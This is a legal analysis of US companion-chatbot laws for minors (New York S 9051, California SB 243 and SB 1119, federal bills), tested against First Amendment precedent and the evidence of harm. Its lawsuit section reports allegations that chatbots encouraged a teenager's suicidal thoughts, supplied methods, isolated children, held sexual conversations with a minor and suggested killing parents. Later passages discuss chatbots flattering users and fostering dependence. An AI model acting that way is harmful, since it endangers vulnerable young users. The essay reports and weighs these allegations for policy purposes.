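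For ordinary chatbots, the evidence is mostly what users say about them. In one survey of students aged 18 and over, 3 percent of those who used an AI companion said it had kept them from attempting suicide. The researchers could not check this, but the same is true of many reports of harm. Schleider and Morris (2026) argue in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* that chatbots could lead teenagers to proven treatment if companies designed them to do so. They warn that a chatbot that only refuses to talk and gives a phone number may protect its developer without helping the user. Users may well not call the number. In a small study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none said they had called a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one.

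### Deaths, lawsuits and what a chat log proves

The most serious claims come from families who have sued. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts over several months, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The family of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13, alleges that characters on Character.AI isolated her and drew her into sexual conversations. Another family alleges that the app's characters turned their autistic teenage son against his parents and suggested that killing them would be understandable.

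No court has found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The Character.AI suits ended in settlements, which do not establish what happened. Supporters of regulation sometimes overlook this. Thayer, for example, writes that *Garcia* continued to trial, although it never reached one, and describes child suicides as a "direct result" of using chatbots.

If the chat logs in these complaints are authentic and complete, they can establish what the chatbot wrote, and some of the published extracts are appalling. Whether the boy would have lived without the conversation is much harder to establish. A jury may decide that for one family by weighing his history, his other troubles and the timing. A legislature that restricts speech for millions of children needs evidence about children in general. Individual cases cannot provide it, because nobody has counted the children in the same danger whom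 a chatbot helped or did not affect.

### What would satisfy the test in *Brown*

The harm with the strongest evidence is that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to users who appear to be minors, which repeated tests have found. There is also experimental evidence that affectionate language makes children aged 11 to 15 feel closer to a chatbot, but none that this closeness hurts them. The evidence for dependence and loneliness in minors consists of correlations and teenagers' own accounts, and the evidence for suicide, violence and delusions consists of case reports. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide.

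How much proof of harm a rule needs depends on what it bans. A ban on sexually explicit role-play with minors needs almost none. Even without a clinical trial, a judge might also uphold a narrow rule against urging a suicidal child to die, since the danger is immediate and the reply has no evident value. A general ban on affectionate companions would need much more evidence. The existing research might be enough under the lenient standard that Judge Clay applied to Ohio's social media law, but it would not be enough under *Brown*.

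Zuromski and colleagues propose following teenagers at high risk, for example after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to. Researchers would match the answers to the teenagers' actual chatbot conversations. That would show whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise before a conversation or after it, which no current study shows. Something else, such as a quarrel at home, could still have caused both.

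To meet Scalia's objections, a study would have to assign children at random. Because it would be unethical to give teenagers a chatbot known to be dangerous, researchers could give two groups the same carefully supervised chatbot and switch off its memory and affectionate language for one of them. A third group could spend the same time on a video game, to test whether any effect was specific to chatbots. The researchers would need to measure sleep, friendships and self-harm for months, since California lost in *Brown* relying on studies that measured children's behavior minutes after a game.

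The trial would also have to be large. In the 2023 federal survey, 9.5 percent of high school students reported a suicide attempt. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 9.5 to 8 percent, researchers would need about 5,600 teenagers in each group.

A cheaper study is already possible. When Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in late 2025, it cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. Researchers could compare users just below the age limit with users just above it, who are otherwise very similar. Some of the younger users will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any effect look smaller than it was. The study would need the company's records, which Character.AI would have to release or a state would have to obtain.

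## Chatbot laws tested provision by provision

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its budget. Pluribus News reported that companies must remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human, and refer anyone who expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the law had taken effect by November, when Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter about it.

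California followed with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) prohibits companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for the minor.

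Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The same month, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or talk about sex explicitly. Almost any chatbot can foreseeably produce almost any sentence, so the safest way to comply would have been to turn minors away. In his veto message, which appears in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, Newsom asked for an approach that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether."

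OpenAI and Common Sense Media then jointly proposed a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), and legislators built two bills on its framework. One, AB 2023, stalled in August. Newsom signed the other, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, along with 12 more bills on children and the internet. SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

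SB 1119 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) sets default limits on a minor's account, lists 14 things that a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing with a minor, and requires risk assessments and independent audits. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027, but the act's repeal of SB 243's special protections for known minors has no delayed date. Unless the legislature corrects this, the three-hour reminders will probably lapse in January, six months before anything replaces them.

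New York went further with S 9051, which Hochul signed on October 28 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from providing 12 "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

In the first weeks of 2026, legislators in 27 states filed 78 chatbot bills, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). By September, a dozen states had companion chatbot laws.

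### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress have introduced several chatbot bills, but none has become law. The GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a broader federal framework in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or acting out romances with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

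The House passed a package of online child safety measures on June 29, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. On August 5 a Senate committee approved four proposals, some about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators call the House package "toothless."

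President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child safety laws in place. Chatbot laws for minors are therefore less exposed than other state AI laws, though the task force could still sue over them.

No court seems to have ruled on a companion chatbot statute yet. One reason may be that injured users, not state officials, mainly enforce SB 243. A company that wants to block a law in advance normally sues the official who would enforce it. In 2021, the Supreme Court largely refused to let Texas abortion clinics sue in advance over a law that only private people could enforce. New York's attorney general will enforce S 9051, so a company could sue the attorney general to try to block that law.

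A company would also have to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The Sixth Circuit helped companies on this point in August with *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), its decision on Tennessee's parental consent law. Judge Batchelder wrote that compliance costs a company can never recover count as irreparable harm, and that a company need not wait until the law has deterred speech. New York is in a different circuit, so judges there don't have to follow the decision.

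The closest rulings and suits involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns pictures of people into sexualized images. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found without hesitation that the balance of harms favored the state, but fake nude pictures of real people are very different from a chatbot's flattery. xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* lists arguments that a companion chatbot company could reuse, including compelled speech, vagueness and users' right to receive information.

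### A tutor, an innkeeper and a general assistant

A chatbot law's definition determines which products it covers. Technology companies have been trying to get states to write definitions that exclude some of their main products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026).

California's definition covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." It depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker intended, and the Assembly committee's staff think ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. New York's definition is wider, covering any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," which describes nearly every chatbot. The law exempts customer service and internal business tools. It also exempts chatbots that provide "efficiency improvements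 or research or technical assistance," if they cannot respond on any other topic.

Suppose a company sells an algebra tutor for 13-year-olds. A judge might accept that tutoring is technical assistance, but the tutor loses the exemption if it can also help with a history essay. The law then bars it from implying that it has a "professional relationship" or an "authority figure role" with the student, which is hard for a tutor to avoid. It may not flatter the student, and the law doesn't specify whether "that's a clever way to factor it" counts as flattery. It also may not use information about her health, or "matters personal to the user," that it learned more than 12 hours earlier. If she mentions on Monday that she has dyslexia, the tutor may not take it into account on Tuesday.

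In a fantasy game, an AI model might write the lines of a village innkeeper. New York bars output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions." The innkeeper is a fictional human, so even a greeting from him breaks this rule. A spy in the same game who asks the player to keep their meeting secret may break the rule against encouraging secrecy. California exempts game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. New York has no such exemption, although *Brown* protects games, which makes this the clearest case of overbreadth in the law.

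A general assistant would have trouble mainly with tone. The law bars output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions," so the assistant could not tell a boy which of two openings for his essay it prefers. If he then wrote that his grandfather had died, "I'm so sorry" would suggest that the chatbot has feelings.

New York could answer that the law forbids design features, and that one sympathetic sentence isn't a feature. A court might adopt this reasonable reading to save the law. But the definition covers features that produce the forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation, and the attorney general may add more features by regulation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins," in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A company that can't tell and risks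 $25,000 each time may stop serving New York's teenagers. The Business Council of New York State predicted this in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

A narrower statute might read:

> 1. An operator shall not knowingly provide a user under 18 with material that is obscene for minors.
> 2. If a user under 18 expresses an intention to commit suicide, the operator shall offer a crisis line and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from supplying a method, helping with a plan or encouraging the act.
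> 3. An operator that designs or markets a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner shall take reasonable measures to prevent it from claiming to be human in answer to a sincere question from a user under 18.

Under this version, the tutor may praise its student and remember her dyslexia, and the innkeeper may be human. The general assistant must follow the rules on sex and suicide, which matters because Adam Raine used ChatGPT, not a companion app. The words "encouraging the act" favor one viewpoint, which is risky after *Chiles*, but a court could strike them and leave the rest of the sentence in force.

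Under the redraft, a companion app could tell a lonely 13-year-old that it loves her and that nobody else understands her. The redraft might not have covered the affectionate last messages that Sewell Setzer received. It also doesn't protect a child who has convinced the company that she is an adult. A separate rule on memory would recover some of the lost protection, since limits on stored data have done better in court than limits on what a service says.

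### How the common provisions compare with earlier laws

The table assumes that courts apply strict scrutiny to rules about content if chatbot replies are speech, and rational-basis review if they are not. It also assumes that if the chatbot is a product, the law can reach defects in its design but not the ideas in its replies.

| Provision | Closest earlier law and its fate | If replies are speech | If replies are not speech | If the chatbot is a product |
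|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for minors | California's violent game ban: struck down | Probably fails | Probably stands | Helps only against a specific feature |
| Age checks for all | Texas's checks on pornographic sites: upheld | Stands for sexual services, doubtful elsewhere | Probably stands, but burdens adults' own messages | A missing check may be a defect |
| Parental consent | Ohio's social media law: upheld on appeal | Unsettled | Probably stands | Little change |
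| Broad definition of "companion" | California's Design Code coverage rule: no longer blocked | Overbroad if it covers games and tutors | Vagueness is the main risk | Must fit the alleged defect |
| Limits on sexual output | New York's magazine law: upheld | Stands if limited to material obscene for minors | Stands | Little change |
| Self-harm protocol | Texas's filtering rule for social media: blocked | Depends on wording | Probably stands | Resembles a safety device |
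| "I am an AI" reminder | Ohio's rule on lawyers' advertisements: upheld | Probably stands | Same, since the notice is the company's speech | Resembles a product warning |
| Ban on fostering dependence | Arkansas's ban on harmful features: blocked | Probably fails | Stands if clear enough | Helps with memory or fake typing |
| Time limit | Virginia's one-hour default: blocked | Close | Still limits the user's messages | Close |
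| Audit | California's Design Code assessments: blocked | Doubtful | Probably stands | Resembles safety testing |
| Private lawsuit | Alabama's libel award in *Sullivan*: overturned | Needs proof of fault | Ordinary injury law | Strict liability possible |

### Bans, age checks and parents

Neither California nor New York bans minors from chatbots outright. New York comes close for companion apps, because an app has little left to offer if its characters cannot be portrayed as human, as having feelings or as knowing the user. The GUARD Act would impose a ban. If chatbot replies are speech, California's defeat in *Brown* is a serious problem for any such law, since the evidence that companionship itself hurts children is weaker than the evidence about dangerous replies. Florida's ban on social media accounts for children under 14 gives states some hope, because it defines platforms partly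 by features such as endless scrolling and remains in force while the lawsuit continues. A chatbot ban based on notifications and stored profiles would fit that precedent better than one based on friendship, because friendship depends on what the chatbot says.

New York lets a company provide any of the 12 features only after it has used an approved method to find that the user is not a minor. Read literally, the law requires adults to pass an age check before a chatbot may give them an opinion. *Paxton* supports age checks for sexually explicit output, but its reasoning does not extend to opinions, which adults and children both have a right to hear. The law does limit the intrusion by requiring companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and generally to delete the data at once. These limits answer part of Justice Kagan's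 worry in *Paxton* about records of what people watch.

California's SB 1119 lets companies either determine each user's age, relying first on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store passes along, or treat everyone as a child. The Ninth Circuit doubted that a similar choice in the Design Code restricted what anyone could read, because that choice affected only privacy protections. That reasoning fits SB 1119 less well, because a company that treats everyone as a child must try to prevent its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a 40-year-old, and must stop him after two hours a day until it actually knows his age. This resembles the Michigan law in *Butler*, which limited adults to what was fit for children, although the state can reply that the company chose not to determine users' ages.

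California lets parents loosen the restrictions on a child's account. Only a parent can turn on push notifications or lengthen the time limits, and parents can shut off access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so a teenager whose parents ignore the app gets less of it than one whose parents approve. New York's law doesn't mention parents, so a mother who thinks a role-playing app helps her shy son practice conversation can't give him permission to use it. The Supreme Court criticized the Communications Decency Act for leaving parents the same lack of choice, whereas the law in Ginsberg let parents buy the magazines for their children.

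### Sexual replies and suicide

A limit on sexual output should be the safest provision, because *Ginsberg* lets states keep material that is obscene for minors from them. New York's S 9051 is harder to defend than it needs to be. It bars output that describes or facilitates "sexually explicit conduct," a term whose definition it takes from the federal child pornography statute, which Congress wrote for pictures. It also has no exception for material with serious value, so it could reach a frank answer about contraception or a summary of a love scene in a novel. Courts struck down Illinois's ban on sexually explicit games partly because it lacked the same exception.

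California made the opposite mistake. SB 1119 bars "obscene matter" under the state Penal Code's definition for adults, when it could have used the code's separate definition of matter harmful to minors. The clause therefore misses much of the sexual role-play that a state may keep from a 14-year-old. Another clause, against simulating romantic interest, will catch some of it but also covers chaste romance, to which *Ginsberg* doesn't apply.

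The wording of the self-harm rules matters even more. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" for users of every age. Read literally, that includes a discussion of *Hamlet* with a college student. For minors, SB 1119 requires companies to reduce the risk of a statement that "promotes" suicide. This narrower rule restricts less speech but discriminates by viewpoint, since it targets only statements in favor of suicide. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Texas's filtering rule rested on Section 230, so it gives little guidance on whether the First Amendment allows such a distinction.

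A requirement to give users a crisis number is easier to defend. In *NIFLA* the Supreme Court objected to a required notice about the state's services rather than the speaker's own, and a company could raise the same objection to the public 988 crisis line. But the number isn't controversial, and the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

Under SB 1119, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, though newspapers have described the parental alert as mandatory. The company may not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about any notice. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously hurt himself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable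 and keep the records for at least three years. These rules meet the strongest objection to parental alerts, that some children are in danger from their parents. Some teenagers will still say less to the chatbot once they know a parent may hear about it, and their own messages are protected speech whether or not the chatbot's replies are.

### Reminders and warnings

A notice that the user is talking to a machine states a plain fact about the company's own product, so it fits *Zauderer*, the case about a lawyer whose advertisement left out court costs, better than almost any other disclosure in these laws. A ruling that chatbot replies aren't speech would change little, because the notice comes from the company.

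SB 243 also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors," and SB 1119 leaves this requirement in place. The warning is a judgment, like the "18" sticker Illinois tried to put on video games. A company could challenge it by citing the ruling against Colorado's social media labels. NetChoice has cited that ruling in its New York suit, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

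Reminders may be easy to defend because they have so little effect. The Assembly committee's staff quote research finding that users often know a companion is not a person and still find the attachment meaningful. A girl who has been told three times in an evening that her companion is software may not feel differently after a fourth reminder.

### Affection, praise and time

SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from giving a child "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context," encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming a special understanding of the child. New York bars flattery altogether. The closest earlier law is Arkansas's ban on harmful social media features, which a judge blocked because it covered too much protected speech. The Ninth Circuit also blocked several parts of California's Design Code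 because their standards were vague. SB 1119 improves on the Design Code in one respect. Its test is whether psychological harm would be severe for "a reasonable child," so a company doesn't break the law just because one unusually sensitive user takes a reply badly.

California's phrase "reasonable measures" may matter as much as the list. Because a model picks its words partly by chance, it will flatter some users over millions of conversations. In California, compliance would then depend on whether the company took sensible precautions. New York's law sets no such standard for the output, so one bad reply could be a violation even if the company had tested the model carefully. A company could object by citing *Smith v. California*, the bookseller's case. If replies aren't speech, that objection is much weaker, and New York would mainly have to defend its wording against the ordinary rule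 on vagueness.

California limits minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. A federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour default for social media on February 27, 2026, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). A teenager who reaches California's one-hour limit on addictive feeds can still read other posts, but a chatbot offers no such alternative. After two hours, a girl writing a story and a boy studying for a chemistry test both have to stop. Because the rule applies whatever they discuss, a judge would probably use intermediate scrutiny. A limit that counted only time with invented characters would spare the chemistry student but would look more content-based. Even if the chatbot's replies were not considered speech, that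 would not end the case, because the girl is writing too.

The ban on push notifications may be more vulnerable in court. Judge Davila blocked an earlier California restriction on social media notifications to minors. Unlike that restriction, SB 1119 lets a parent switch the notifications on.

### Audits and private lawsuits

SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risk that a new or substantially changed chatbot will cause physical, financial or serious emotional harm to children, and to reduce that risk, before releasing it. The Design Code's assessments failed because companies had to give the state an opinion on whether lawful speech was harmful. A chatbot company could object that SB 1119 demands the same kind of opinion about its model's replies. If the replies aren't speech, that objection mostly disappears, and the assessment looks like a car maker's crash test. A company that won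 this point might still have to report facts, such as how often its safeguards failed in testing.

Independent audits start in 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The full report stays confidential, but the company has to post a summary. An auditor who checks whether the memory setting is off is verifying a fact, while one who decides whether praise was excessive is judging speech. SB 243 separately requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The Ninth Circuit has treated a similar requirement to report the number of privacy requests as harmless, though Davila blocked a rule that made platforms publish how many minors used them.

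California's SB 243 lets an injured user collect at least $1,000 for each violation without proving a loss of that size. The state's SB 1119 gives a child only actual damages, and requires serious emotional distress if the harm was emotional. SB 1119 is safer under *Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court worried about awards out of proportion to the injury. Its duties on flattery and romance also require only reasonable measures, so a plaintiff has to show some fault. New York's new law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can choose test cases more carefully than thousands of private plaintiffs would. A pending New York bill, S 5668, would fine companies when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply leads to demonstrable harm. FIRE calls it a misinformation law, and it would be the hardest of these liability rules to defend.

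### What companies already offer

Under strict scrutiny, a state has to explain why a less restrictive measure would not work, so challengers will cite the companies' own safeguards in every case. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. xAI has a children's mode behind a PIN. Google tightened its content rules for teenage users of Gemini. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors, and Meta had also barred minors from its chatbots by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

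These measures have obvious weaknesses. A parental control protects only children whose parents use it. Snap's chief executive told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used the company's Family Center, while some 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat. That is about 1 percent, between the cable blocking rate in *Playboy* and the telephone blocking rate that persuaded the Second Circuit. A user can evade a ban by opening another account. The Assembly committee's analysis describes an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence, and learned only after the shooting that she had opened a second one.

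Age prediction does not depend on parents, and it spares most adults from showing identification. But it misclassifies some minors and some adults. If a company sets the system to catch more 15-year-olds, it will also put more adults in the restricted version. Independent figures on how often the system misclassifies people would help a court more than the company's assurance that it works.

The industry's ratings helped defeat California in *Brown*, but by then government tests had shown that most shops enforced them. Nobody has run a comparable public test of chatbots by having minors try to get past the age limits and counting how many succeed. Justice Breyer's worry in that case also applies here, since a company that bars minors under threat of a lawsuit can let them back in later.

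States can answer some of this by requiring safeguards. California's SB 1119 makes companies promote their parental controls with reminders and tutorials, and test every two years whether parents and children can find them. In *Playboy*, Justice Kennedy faulted the government for not trying something close to this. If a company challenges New York's S 9051 and the court applies strict scrutiny, the state will have to explain why it needed a flat ban on 12 features when California relied on reasonable measures and settings that parents can change.
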